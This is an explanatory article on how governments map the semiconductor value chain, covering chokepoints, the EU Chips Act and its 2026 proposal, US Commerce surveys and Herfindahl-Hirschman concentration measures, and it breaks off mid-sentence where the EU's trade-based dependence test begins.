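# How governments map the semiconductor value chain: market concentration, barriers to entry and technology type

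## What is the semiconductor value chain, and why do governments map it?

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon, or a similar material, that carries electronic circuits. The semiconductor value chain comprises all the activities that turn raw materials and designs into finished chips, including the supply of software, equipment and materials to chipmakers. Firms in North America, Europe and East Asia share this work, but some steps have very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, supplies all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. Such a step is called a chokepoint because it has so few substitutes that whoever controls it can stop the steps that depend on it. Since about 2020, governments have been trying to find chokepoints by mapping the value chain. This means compiling a structural description of who supplies what,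 usually as a table rather than a picture, and updating it over months or years.

### From design to finished product

Work on a processor for an AI data centre begins with designers, who decide what the chip has to do, plan its architecture and check the design on a test bench. A modern chip has billions of transistors (tiny switches), too many to place by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks from other firms, such as a processor core or a USB interface, and build them into the design. An annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico* puts design at about half of the value added in the chain, with little spending on buildings and machines. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries.) EDA and licensed blocks add about another 4%.

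The design then goes to a factory, or fab, for front-end manufacture. The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects light through a photomask, a plate that bears the pattern for that layer, and a developer washes part of the resist away. The remaining resist works as a stencil. Etching removes the film the stencil leaves exposed, and ion implantation changes how the silicon conducts. Then the fab strips the resist, polishes the surface and starts on the next layer. In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, Hess and Kleinhans (2022) count more than 1,000 process steps, over 50 types of equipment and up to 400 chemicals. Front-end work accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital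 spending, and a single fab for the most advanced chips can cost $20 billion to $30 billion.

Chipmaking steps run in series, so a fab that runs out of one gas cannot skip the step that uses it. It also cannot switch suppliers overnight, because chipmakers and equipment makers test and approve a gas together with its exact impurities, cylinder and valve, a process called qualification. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed second EU Chips Act, estimates that a new qualification takes several weeks to months. A useful map therefore has to cover individual chemicals, including those on which chipmakers spend little.

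In back-end manufacturing, a plant, often in another country, cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each one in a package that protects it and connects it to other components, and tests the packaged chip. The package of an AI processor usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. According to the OECD, back-end work accounts for roughly 5% of value added and 10% to 15% of capital spending. The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into the data centre.

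Different types of chip have different value chains, which share most of their steps and differ in a few. Hess and Kleinhans distinguish seven broad product families. Four of them (memory, logic, micro and analog) account for about 80% of sales, and the rest comes from optoelectronics, discrete components and sensors. Memory chips are commodities made on ordinary silicon wafers, and their makers depend on scale. Radio-frequency chips for 5G networks require specialised expertise and different materials, such as gallium nitride.

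Firms also divide the work in different ways. A fabless firm designs and sells chips but owns no fab, a foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, and an integrated device manufacturer (IDM) designs and makes its own. Some contractors only package and test chips, and some companies, such as car or phone makers, design chips for their own products. Fabless firms now design most advanced logic chips and foundries make them, because few companies can afford to do both. In the EU, by contrast, IDMs take about 97% of chip manufacturing revenue. The business model matters when counting capacity. Intel's fab at Leixlip in Ireland can start an estimated 35,000 wafers a month on an advanced process, but according to the European Commission that capacity serves Intel's own products, so a European start-up could not use it to make an AI chip.

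### Why governments had no picture of the chain

Governments have little direct involvement in the semiconductor industry. They do not make chips, and Hess and Kleinhans put their purchases, including military ones, at around 1% of global sales. They also write that policymakers in Europe and the United States had paid the industry little attention for almost a decade before the shortages of 2020.

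According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, quantitative data on the sector was until recently "collected and prepared by the industry for the industry", with little regard for matters such as the geographical spread of manufacturing. Commercial databases list how many wafers a fab can start each month, but they have incomplete data on which kinds of chip it can make and limited coverage of China. The OECD took even the shares of value added quoted above from an industry source, a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body.

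Chip buyers are often not much better informed. In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1*, Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena (2022) point out that it is hard to learn where the maker of a particular microcontroller does its front-end and back-end work, or whether it outsources either. A carmaker that doesn't know which factories make its chips is presumably even less likely to know who supplies those factories with gases.

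Customs statistics do not fill the gap. The EU imported €43.6 billion worth of chips in 2024, 35% of it from China and Taiwan, but those figures mostly capture the last stage of production. A chip made in a European fab and packaged in a Chinese plant can be counted as an import from China. Chips that arrive inside a finished phone or server do not appear in the figures.

The chain crosses too many borders for any one authority to map alone. Hillrichs and Wölfl find in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* that nine core countries across three continents dominate trade in chips, their materials and the equipment to make them. A ministry can question the firms on its own territory, but that gives it only a limited view of the chain. The European Commission concludes that no EU member state can get the necessary insight alone, and calls the chain "highly opaque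 and fragmented to public authorities".

Governments have obtained only limited information by asking companies to provide it voluntarily. When the US Department of Commerce requested information about the shortages in September 2021, it received 164 responses, only 44 of them from semiconductor companies, as Kleinhans and colleagues note. The European Commission and the member states later used surveys, workshops and interviews to ask firms about their suppliers, customers and stocks. Firms were free not to answer, and the responses provided too little information to identify the critical dependencies. Firms also have a legitimate reason to withhold these details, since competitors could use them.

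Governments kept trying to map the value chain because of a series of expensive surprises. From 2020, demand for chips exceeded the capacity to make them, and the shortage cost the European car industry more than €100 billion over 2021 and 2022, according to an estimate by the insurer Allianz cited by the European Commission. Export restrictions followed. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in 2025 a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia held up deliveries to carmakers. In a shortage, a government wants to know when chips will arrive, but when countries restrict exports, it wants to know who could cut off its supply and whose supply it could cut off in turn. Hess and Kleinhans observe that even a government opposed to export controls needs to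 know this, because other governments may use them.

### Mapping and monitoring

Governments have responded by mapping the chain, which means describing its structure, and by monitoring it, which means tracking current supply, demand and disruptions over days or weeks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the first Chips Act, covers them in separate articles.

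Kleinhans and colleagues think governments should do the mapping and leave the monitoring to industry. If an earthquake stops a factory that makes a certain microcontroller, whether anyone runs short depends on whether a washing machine or a hospital scanner can take another company's part, how much stock distributors and customers hold, and whether another foundry can make the same chip. Nobody outside the companies involved can keep track of all that. Forecasting is just as hard. Kleinhans and colleagues compared specialist analysts' one-year forecasts for 2014 to 2021 and found that they missed the size of the market by about 6% on average. At the turn of 2015, all the analysts predicted growth in a year when the market shrank. The Commission expected to run the entire Chips Act with nine extra full-time staff. Perhaps the strongest objection is that even a government with perfect data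 could do little, since only companies can change their stocks, find substitutes or move production.

The European Commission has drawn nearly the opposite lesson. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the first Chips Act. The accompanying impact assessment attributes weak monitoring to the EU's lack of legal power to make firms hand over data outside a declared crisis. It considers remedies including a platform where businesses would share supply-chain information with each other, and a right for authorities to request aggregate data from the platform before a crisis begins. This partly fits the argument of Kleinhans and colleagues, since companies would exchange the detailed information among themselves. But aggregate data would probably not settle the earthquake case, which depends on the particular part and product.

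Mapping avoids most of these difficulties because the facts it records change slowly. Hess and Kleinhans consider an update every six months enough, and would start from existing commercial data sets. A government can impose an export licence overnight, but the licence only does harm where a dependence already exists, and that dependence will usually have been there for years.

### What Kleinhans and Hess would put on the map

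Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Julia Hess work on chip policy at interface, a think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020) wrote an overview of the value chain for policymakers, on the premise that no region could hold all of it. Hess and Kleinhans (2022) turned that kind of overview into a procedure that a government unit could repeat.

They want the map to cover three levels: inputs, production steps and products. Public debate tends to focus on the production steps and overlook the chemicals and machines those steps depend on. For every item on each level, they ask the same three groups of questions.

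- **The market.** How concentrated is it, by company and by country? Who are the main players, and what are their business models? How large is the market and how fast does it grow? How tightly are suppliers and customers bound to each other? Is the product off the shelf or made to order?
- **The technology.** What type is it and what is it for? Is it experimental, or near the end of its life? Do other industries need it? Does it have military uses, or could a hostile supplier use it to compromise the finished chip?
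- **The barriers to entry.** Does a newcomer need a great deal of capital, scale or labour? Does it need rare skills? Are customers locked in to their present vendors? What part do certification, intellectual property and licences play?

Hess and Kleinhans insist on reading the three groups together, with good reason. If two firms hold a market that others could enter within a year, new competitors may well solve the problem. That is less likely if entrants would first need a decade to build up the same know-how. However, the list consists only of questions, with no thresholds or scores, so two analysts could fill it in identically and still disagree about which item is a chokepoint. It also has no explicit question about whether another chip or fab could replace one that is lost, which the OECD treats as a main question in its own work on fabs.

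Answering every question about every market would take years, so Hess and Kleinhans suggest starting with a narrow market that policy is likely to affect soon, such as photoresist for EUV lithography. They also suggest that governments spending tens of billions of euros on chip subsidies spend a thousandth as much on understanding the industry.

### The general form of a map

With a little rearrangement these questions become a grid. Its rows are inputs, steps and products. Lock-in, meaning the cost and delay a customer faces in switching supplier, turns up in two of the groups above and gets a column to itself here, as does security. The row for photoresist draws on the annexes to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026); the other two rows are open, to show where a step and a product would go. (The label "28 nm" names a generation of manufacturing process.)

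| Item | Concentration | Barriers to entry | Lock-in | Technology type | Security relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input:** photoresist | Japanese suppliers hold about 90%, notably JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Sustained research; extreme purity, since trace contamination ruins chips | High: supplier and fab develop the resist together, and a switch can mean lengthy requalification | Light-sensitive film for deep and extreme ultraviolet lithography | High: a lasting stoppage can halt fabs, and governments have already intervened |
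| **Step:** 28 nm front-end manufacture | | | | | |
| **Product:** memory chips | | | | | |

The intervention in the last column has already happened. In 2019 Japan changed its export licensing for certain chip chemicals bound for South Korea, including EUV photoresist, and South Korean chipmakers faced uncertain supplies. A Japanese state-backed fund has since bought JSR. None of this would show up in a ranking by sales, because photoresist is a comparatively small business.

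The 90% figure deserves some caution. The European Commission took it from a US government trade guide, and it treats all photoresist as one product, even though a fab cannot use deep ultraviolet resist in place of EUV resist. It also counts suppliers by nationality, which may be enough for a government worried about Japanese export licences, but a government worried about earthquakes would need to know where the plants are.

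## Which governments have drawn maps, and how do they get the data?

A government can fill in such a grid for the whole chain by buying commercial data, reading customs records, asking companies, or ordering them to answer. The European Union and the United States have published the most about their attempts. Both asked companies to answer voluntarily during the shortage that began in 2020. The United States has since relied on a law that requires companies to answer, while the EU is still debating how far to compel them.

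### The EU's mapping duty

The European Commission began mapping the semiconductor value chain before it had a law to rely on. In February 2022 it recommended that member states monitor the sector together, and a group of national experts started work. A consultation of companies followed in the second half of that year. JRC (2023), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, complemented the consultation and drew on a mapping of the EU companies in the chain. The JRC found that nearly 80% of those companies' input suppliers and 63% of their customers were outside the EU. These percentages appear to count companies, so they give a supplier with ten competitors the same weight as a sole supplier.

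The 2023 Chips Act made mapping mandatory for the Commission. Article 19 requires it to describe the products and infrastructure that depend on chips, the industries that use them, and the main segments and dependencies of the supply chain. The Commission does this with the European Semiconductor Board, on which the member states are represented, and uses the results to develop early warning indicators. But it can compel firms to provide information only after the Council, made up of national ministers, has declared a semiconductor crisis. The Council had not done so by November 2025, when the Commission stopped collecting data for its evaluation of the Act.

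This work has produced several public reports, including the JRC's *EU’s strengths and weaknesses in the global semiconductor sector* (March 2025), which covers trade dependencies, equipment makers, the chip market and demand from the car industry. The Commission has also published the method behind SCAN, its monitoring system, but keeps the system itself internal. According to the Commission's evaluation, SCAN mainly tracks dependencies product by product using customs data, so it has the same gaps as customs statistics. Since 2023, companies have also been able to report disruptions through an alert system. The Commission did not sign a contract for outside help with gathering supply-chain data and regularly calculating its indicators until September 2025, two years after the Act took effect.

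In a separate exercise under the EU's economic security strategy, the Commission and the member states assessed two risks. The first was that tensions in the Indo-Pacific would cut off advanced chips, and they concluded that a severe shortage would significantly harm the car, space, defence and telecoms industries. The second was that technology for making chip equipment would leak to other countries, in which case European firms could lose their lead. The second risk concerns what others need from Europe, so a map of only Europe's own dependencies would leave it out.

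*The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the evaluation as finding that the Commission now has "only partial system-level visibility". Monitoring concentrates on chip manufacturers and on products that customs officers record. Information about materials, equipment, design tools, distributors and the industries that use chips remains scattered.

Early participation in the evaluation was low, so the evaluators added 17 workshops and 17 interviews. The surveys drew 24 replies from national authorities, 17 from research and design organisations, 16 from supply-chain companies and seven from industrial users of chips. An open public consultation drew another 103. Seven companies are too few to represent all the European makers of cars, aircraft, medical scanners and factory robots. Lotito notes that the evaluation contains no systematic assessment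 of expected European demand by application, sector or generation of technology. Without one, a map can show which chips are hard to replace but not which European users depend on them.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

Article 33 of the Commission's June 2026 proposal would replace Article 19 and keep companies' contributions to the map voluntary. The Commission would start with public and commercial data and non-confidential information that companies provide. If that were not enough, it could send "voluntary requests" to companies in the EU. The permanent map would therefore use much the same kinds of data as today's. The Commission would give the European Semiconductor Board only aggregate results.

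Two other articles would create new sources of data. Article 34 would set up the Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform, a "digital twin" of the supply chain, or a computer model that companies supply with their own data. The Platform would run stress tests, warn members of coming problems and publish indicators of resilience on a dashboard. Members would see combined results that they could not trace to any one company. The Platform's legal representative would have to tell the Commission about current or expected disruptions without undue delay. The European Commission plans, according to its impact assessment, to pay for setting up the Platform and then leave its governance to the companies, which would eventually have to finance it. Joining would be voluntary except for certain projects and facilities that receive public money.

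It is not quite clear what data companies would upload. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum mentions sharing "non-commercially sensitive information in an aggregated form". But a stress test needs details such as which plant supplies a fab's neon, and companies generally regard these as sensitive. Article 34 also calls for a secure processing environment, which would hardly be necessary for aggregated, non-sensitive data. The Platform would probably need confidential details, so its usefulness would depend heavily on whether companies trusted it enough to provide them.

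Article 38 would let the Commission compel companies to provide information. If the Commission learned of a risk of serious disruption, it would call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board. After consulting the Board, it could request information from the Platform or from individual companies outside it. The request would have to state its purpose and be proportionate. A company would have to reply by a deadline and could face penalties for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Any company in the chain that offers products or services in the EU could receive a request, including a Japanese chemicals supplier, though collecting a penalty from a firm with no European assets might be difficult.

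Members of the Platform would not have to answer individual requests, which gives companies a good reason to join. Before a crisis, the Commission could demand details from outsiders but would get only aggregate data about members. If nearly every important company joined, the Commission could end up with plenty of aggregate data but very few companies it could question directly.

Some companies could not join even if they wanted to, because only "domestic undertakings" would be eligible. The definition is based on ownership and includes companies whose owners come from the EU, from countries that have a free-trade agreement or a chip partnership with the EU, or from signatories of the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have joined that agreement, but China has not. Nexperia, which has a Chinese parent, would therefore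 seem to be ineligible, even though the Commission cites the dispute over it as a reason for the new law.

SEMI Europe, the European chip industry's association, objects to this restriction in its position paper *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). It asks the EU to open the Platform to every chip production facility in the Union, subject to security safeguards. For the law as a whole, it wants officials to judge whether a company is domestic by its European operating company and direct parent, not its ultimate shareholders. The first request makes sense for a map, because customers depend on a factory no matter who owns it. The second is riskier, because a foreign owner could put a European holding company between itself and the operating company, leaving the safeguards as the only protection.

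The proposal would also make public purchasing a source of data. Public authorities could ask bidders to declare what share of the chips in their products comes from domestic suppliers and what they would do if a supplier failed. National authorities would check the named suppliers and keep a list. Under Article 32, the Commission could label a sector "risk-prone" and recommend that its companies map their own suppliers and customers. If they did too little, the Commission could order measures such as a risk assessment, a second supplier or a stockpile. This approach leaves the work to chip users, who know their own products, though many would first have to find out where their chips come from.

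The proposal is not yet law because the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) reports that it went to Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. The Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress on 28 October 2026. The 2023 Act remains in force until a successor repeals it, and Articles 33, 34 and 38 may change before then.

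### The United States: from asking to ordering

In February 2021 President Biden gave the Commerce Department 100 days to review the chip supply chain. The department's report, published that June, mapped design, fabrication, packaging, materials and equipment, and described American strengths and weaknesses in each. Its best-known figure, that the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, came from the industry's trade association and that association's consultants.

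The Commerce Department's questionnaire of September 2021 was closer to monitoring than mapping. To find out why the chip shortage persisted, the department asked chipmakers about their stocks, order backlogs and three largest customers for each product, and asked buyers which chips they could not get. Answering was voluntary, although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had other tools if companies withheld information. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, replied but said it had disclosed nothing about specific customers.

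The 164 replies have no response rate because the department put out an open call and did not draw a sample. The 44 replies from semiconductor companies may still cover much of the industry, since a few dozen companies make most of the world's chips and, according to the department's January 2022 summary, the respondents included nearly every major producer. The replies showed that the median buyer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Companies were apparently willing to share numbers like these, which are harmless once averaged, but much less willing to name their customers.

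For later work, the department could require companies to answer its questions. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives it this power when it studies the industries that national defence depends on, and wilful refusal is an offence. Congress cited the power when it ordered a review of the American microelectronics industry, which the department published in December 2023. In January 2024 the department began a survey of how American companies obtain mature chips, the older types used in cars, appliances and weapons, and in particular how many came from China.

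Raimondo described the results in December 2024. About two-thirds of the American products in the survey contained Chinese-made mature chips, and about half of the companies, including some defence suppliers, did not know where their chips came from. The first figure is a weaker measure of dependence than it seems, because it counts a product with one easily replaced Chinese chip the same as a product with fifty. The second suggests that legal powers may not fill the gaps in the map, since companies can't report what they don't know.

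In April 2025 the department opened another inquiry, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, into whether chip imports threaten national security. Presidents have used section 232 to impose tariffs. Such an investigation collects much of the same information as a mapping exercise, but companies have more reason to slant their answers when a tariff may depend on them.

The European Commission treats the American system as a model because the US government can order disclosure for national security purposes. Its impact assessment cites section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a power to investigate and respond to unfair foreign trade practices. A closer comparison would be section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorises surveys that the Commerce Department designs one at a time for a stated purpose. These surveys do not provide the continuous, real-time view of the supply chain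 that the Commission says it lacks, and nothing in the published American results suggests that the US government has one.

### The OECD and other governments

The OECD has no power over companies. Its Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, set up in 2023, brings officials together to compare policies and data. The network first worked on shared definitions, because governments cannot add up their figures if they define a mature chip or a power chip differently. *Chips, nodes and wafers* (2024) proposed a common way of classifying chips and factories, and *The chip landscape* (2025) applied it to data on fabs around the world. The OECD relies largely on commercial factory databases for its raw data, so errors in those databases carry over into its work. Neither Taiwan nor China is a member of the OECD, so a large part of the world's chipmaking capacity lies outside its members' territory.

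Britain has commissioned more modest studies, which describe its own chip companies and their specialities, such as design and compound semiconductors (chips made from materials other than plain silicon). They support a national strategy published in May 2023. The studies help the government decide what to subsidise, but they are less useful for identifying which foreign suppliers could halt production at a British factory. The government also learns about the sector through the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to report certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive fields, but this produces information only when a company changes hands.

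Japan has tried a compromise between asking companies for data and ordering them to provide it. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 allows ministries to question companies that make, import or sell goods the government has designated as critical, which have included semiconductors since December 2022. Companies must try to answer, but face no penalty if they don't. This may work better in Japan, where ministries and large companies have long consulted each other, than in a country where companies would turn first to their lawyers.

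South Korea built its system after a different shortage nearly caused a transport crisis. In 2021 China restricted exports of urea, which diesel lorries need for their exhaust systems and which few South Korean officials had thought about. The government responded with an early warning system for about 4,000 imported goods on which the country depends heavily. The system covers many kinds of imports, including chip materials, but it tends to miss differences between products that share a customs code, such as different grades of the same chemical.

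The available evidence for Taiwan and China is mostly lists and licences. In December 2023 Taiwan published a list of 22 core technologies to protect, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nm and below. The list shows which technologies the government considers worth protecting, but does not show who supplies whom.

China gets information through its export licences. For gallium and germanium, it required exporters to document the final user and intended use of each shipment. In 2025 Western companies told the *Financial Times* that officials had asked for production details and confidential customer lists before approving exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. A government that controls a material can learn about foreign industry in detail without a survey, because companies that need the material have little choice but to answer.

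| Programme | Purpose | Scope | Must firms answer? | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023 Chips Act | Security of supply | EU chip sector and its dependencies | Only after the Council declares a crisis | Studies and the SCAN method |
| EU, 2026 proposal | The same, with earlier warning | The same, plus a model of the supply chain | Also after an alert, unless they belong to the Platform | None yet |
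| US, 2021 review and questionnaire | Find weak points, then explain the shortage | Whole chain; stocks and orders | No | Full report; summary of replies |
| US, industrial base surveys | Defence needs and reliance on Chinese chips | Makers and buyers of chips | Yes | Summary findings |
| OECD network | Common definitions and data | Chips and fabs worldwide | No | Policy papers |
| Japan, 2022 Act | Secure supply of critical goods | Makers, importers and sellers | They must try, without penalty | Designated goods |

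### Should companies have to answer?

The European Commission's best evidence for compulsory data collection is the limited response to the voluntary questions in its joint risk assessment with the member states. The Commission says the missing information is mostly about supplier relationships, capacity and stocks, which only companies hold. Under the 2023 Act, the Commission also needs concrete and reliable evidence of a serious shortage to propose a crisis declaration, but it cannot demand that evidence until the declaration has gone through. Article 38 would remove this circularity, which seems to be the strongest argument for it.

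The European Commission also cites an exercise on 24 November 2025, in which officials from all 27 member states worked through a fictional disruption at the world's chipmaking hubs. Each had a briefing on their own country that the Joint Research Centre had compiled from its mapping work. According to the Commission, they concluded that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise data even before a crisis. This deserves some weight, because the participants had the existing map in front of them and found it insufficient. But officials who simulate a shortage will nearly always want more information, and the exercise could not show whether having it would have led them to better decisions.

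However, the American survey suggests that compelling companies to answer works only if they have the information. Chipmakers know where they make their chips and whom they buy gases from, but buyers often know only the distributor. A legal duty to answer would therefore achieve most if governments questioned suppliers, and much less if they questioned the carmakers and hospital suppliers whose vulnerability worries them. According to its own impact assessment, the Commission also has too few specialised staff and too little analytical expertise for continuous monitoring, and a large volume of compulsory replies would not help with that.

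Industry's strongest objection is about confidentiality. SEMI Europe wants the law to require the highest level of data security and encryption for the Platform. The usual remedy is to publish only totals, but this fails in concentrated markets. Suppose two companies supply a certain gas, and the Platform reports that together they hold 1,000 cylinders. The company with 600 can work out that its rival has 400, which is useful when setting prices and may also be a problem under competition law. If there is only one supplier, the total reveals exactly how much it holds. Publishing totals therefore protects companies least at the chokepoints, where there are few suppliers and governments have the most reason to worry.

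Industry is divided over what the monitoring should cover. According to Lotito, Airbus, which buys chips, and Air Liquide, which supplies gases to chipmakers, have both called for more comprehensive monitoring and mapping of the chain, including chokepoints. SEMI Europe, by contrast, would have the monitoring concentrate on the "economic health and funding gaps" of segments in which Europe is strong. The resulting map would show where companies need money rather than where Europe could lose its supply. Companies may also worry about how the Commission will use their replies to its requests. It could treat them as evidence for labelling a sector risk-prone, and a candid reply could then lead to an order to stockpile.

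A detailed map could also help an adversary find the easiest ways to hurt Europe, for example by listing every material with one supplier and a two-week stock. Recording that ASML is the only maker of EUV machines reveals nothing new, because that is widely known. The obscure dependencies are the ones worth hiding, but they are also the ones a map is supposed to uncover. Under the proposal, the Platform's representative could answer requests for information only from the Commission, unless a law required otherwise, and crisis requests could not extend to information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security. Those rules would not stop a hacker, and a single database is a more convenient target than hundreds of company files.

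Secrecy has a drawback too, since other governments already collect this information. China's licensing officials may know more about some European companies' use of rare earths than any European ministry does. Article 41 of the proposal, on information gathering in a crisis, would require a European company that received a request from a foreign government about its chip business to send the request and its answer to the Commission. There seems to be little reason to limit this requirement to crises.

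The burden on companies depends mostly on how much officials ask and how often. A continuous feed of every company's inventories and suppliers would be expensive, hard to protect and out of date whenever someone forgot to update it. A compulsory survey of the few dozen companies that make one group of chemicals would cost much less, and it would follow Hess and Kleinhans's advice to start with a narrow market. The Commerce Department's surveys take roughly this form. The Commission could not use Article 38 to run such a survey for the map, because it would have to wait for an alert before sending any compulsory questions.

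## How is market concentration measured?

The simplest measure of market concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest suppliers. If three companies hold 60%, 20% and 10% of a market, the three-firm ratio is 90%. The ratio doesn't reflect how evenly the largest suppliers divide their combined share. It would also be 90% if the three companies held 30% each, but losing the largest supplier would then remove half as much of the market's supply.

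The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates the two cases by squaring each share before adding them up:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share in percent and n is the number of suppliers. The first market scores 3,600 + 400 + 100 = 4,100 and the second scores 2,700. Whoever holds the remaining 10% adds at most 100 points to each score. A single supplier gives 10,000 and ten equal-sized suppliers give 1,000. Some papers write shares as fractions, so the index runs from 0 to 1 and 0.4 means the same as 4,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

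Competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. Under the EU's 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors, officials are unlikely to object if the HHI after the merger is below 1,000, or if it is above 2,000 but the merger adds fewer than 150 points.

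These thresholds don't work well for maps of dependence. Competition authorities want to know whether a few companies could raise prices, so they calculate the HHI from each company's market share. A government worried about export bans or earthquakes uses each country's share instead, and grouping companies by country can raise the HHI but never lower it. Four companies with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500, but if all four are in one country, the HHI by country is 10,000.

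### Two worked examples

Taiwan had 77% of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below in 2023, and South Korea had the other 23%, according to the European Commission's 2026 impact assessment. The HHI by country is therefore 77² + 23² = 5,929 + 529 = 6,458, compared with 5,000 for two countries with equal shares and 10,000 for a single country.

The shares depend on what counts as foundry capacity. They exclude Intel's fab at Leixlip because it makes Intel's own chips. If Intel's capacity were included and made up, for illustration, a tenth of the new total, Taiwan's share would fall to 69.3%, South Korea's to 20.7% and the HHI to about 5,330. Including Intel might suit a company that buys its processors, but a start-up looking for a foundry would be better served by the shares that exclude it. The shares also put China at zero, although the Chinese foundry SMIC was already making a 7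 nm phone processor for Huawei in 2023.

For memory chips, the same document gives capacity by location:

| Location | Share of memory capacity, 2023 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 41.9 | 1,756 |
| China | 20.8 | 433 |
| Japan | 20.4 | 416 |
| Taiwan | 10.3 | 106 |
| United States | 2.7 | 7 |
| Rest of the world | 3.8 | 0 to 14 |
| **Total** | 99.9 | about 2,720 |

The last region's contribution is given as a range because it depends on how many countries share the 3.8%. An HHI of 2,720 is equivalent to having nearly four equal-sized suppliers, so memory looks much safer than advanced logic.

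However, memory includes several products, and three companies dominate one of them, high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. If they were the only suppliers, the HHI would be at least 3,333 by company and at least 5,000 by country of headquarters. The index also doesn't measure spare capacity. Memory has been in severe shortage since 2025 because demand from AI data centres exceeds what existing fabs can make, even though no large producer has left the market.

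### What to count, and whose it is

Measures of capacity, revenue and trade can give quite different pictures of the same industry. A wafer of AI processors sells for many times as much as a wafer of simple power chips, so a country with advanced fabs has a larger share of revenue than of wafers. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States held 87% of wafer capacity in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by the European Commission. In *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD study, Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues (2023) estimate that the five largest producers accounted for only about three-quarters of the industry's value added in 2018. The two figures are for different years, and value added includes chip design, which wafer capacity leaves out.

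Trade shares describe one buyer's suppliers, which may not resemble the world market. *Semiconductors in the EU* (Cerutti and Nardo, 2023) reports that Japan leads the production of blank wafers with 56%, but the JRC found that only 32% of the EU's wafer imports came from Japan in 2023. The import share may understate the EU's exposure, because if Japanese exports stopped, European fabs would be competing with all other fabs for the remaining wafers.

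A country's share also depends on whether capacity is counted by location or by ownership. The memory table uses location. The United States has a share of 2.7%, even though Micron is one of the three big memory makers, because much of Micron's capacity is in Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. Similarly, Samsung and SK Hynix own part of the capacity in China's 20.8%. Location is the relevant measure for earthquake risk, but ownership is probably more useful for understanding who decides where to build the next fab.

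Ciani and Nardo (2022), in *The position of the EU in the semiconductor value chain*, assigned the turnover of each company along the whole chain to the jurisdiction of its ultimate owner, so a subsidiary in Singapore with a Dutch parent counts as Dutch. They found that in 2020 EU-owned companies had 34% of world turnover in chemicals and gases and 27% in chipmaking equipment, where American companies had 31%. The EU's share of turnover among foundries and fabless firms was negligible.

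The European shares are probably somewhat too high, since the study covers European companies more fully than American or Chinese ones. It can also be hard to assign a company to one country. The JRC lists the gas supplier Linde as German, but its parent company is registered in Ireland and has its head office in England. A region whose companies hold a large market share can still depend on suppliers elsewhere. The European Commission finds that the EU still depends on outside suppliers for many speciality gases, including arsine and phosphine, which fabs use to change how silicon conducts electricity.

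The way a market is defined can obscure concentration as much as the way nationality is defined. The European Commission puts the EU's share of lithography equipment at about 92%, but its share of the "broader" front-end equipment market in single digits. According to the JRC, lithography and mask-making tools made up 30% of front-end equipment sales in 2023. A 92% share of a segment that size would alone be more than a quarter of the whole market. The single-digit figure therefore presumably excludes lithography, but a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell.

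A company can be subject to the export controls of a country where it is neither based nor owned. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together held over 75% of the market for chip design software in 2024. Siemens is German, so a map by headquarters counts one of the three leading suppliers as European. But Siemens entered the business by buying the American company Mentor Graphics, and the European Commission notes that its tools still rely largely on US-origin technology, which potentially exposes them to US export controls. When the United States restricted sales of design software to China in May 2025, Siemens and its American rivals had to cut off Chinese customers until Washington lifted the restriction in July.

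Counting market shares by export-law jurisdiction can change the HHI substantially. Haramboure and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States took 72% of revenue from design software and licensed design blocks in 2021, and Europe 20%. Those shares give an HHI of about 5,600. Some of Europe's share may fall under American export law, though the amount is not known. If half did, the HHI by jurisdiction would be over 6,800.

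### The EU's trade-based test

World market shares are often missing or expensive, whereas every government has customs records. The European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021) set out a test of dependence that needs little else. For each product, officials calculate three things:

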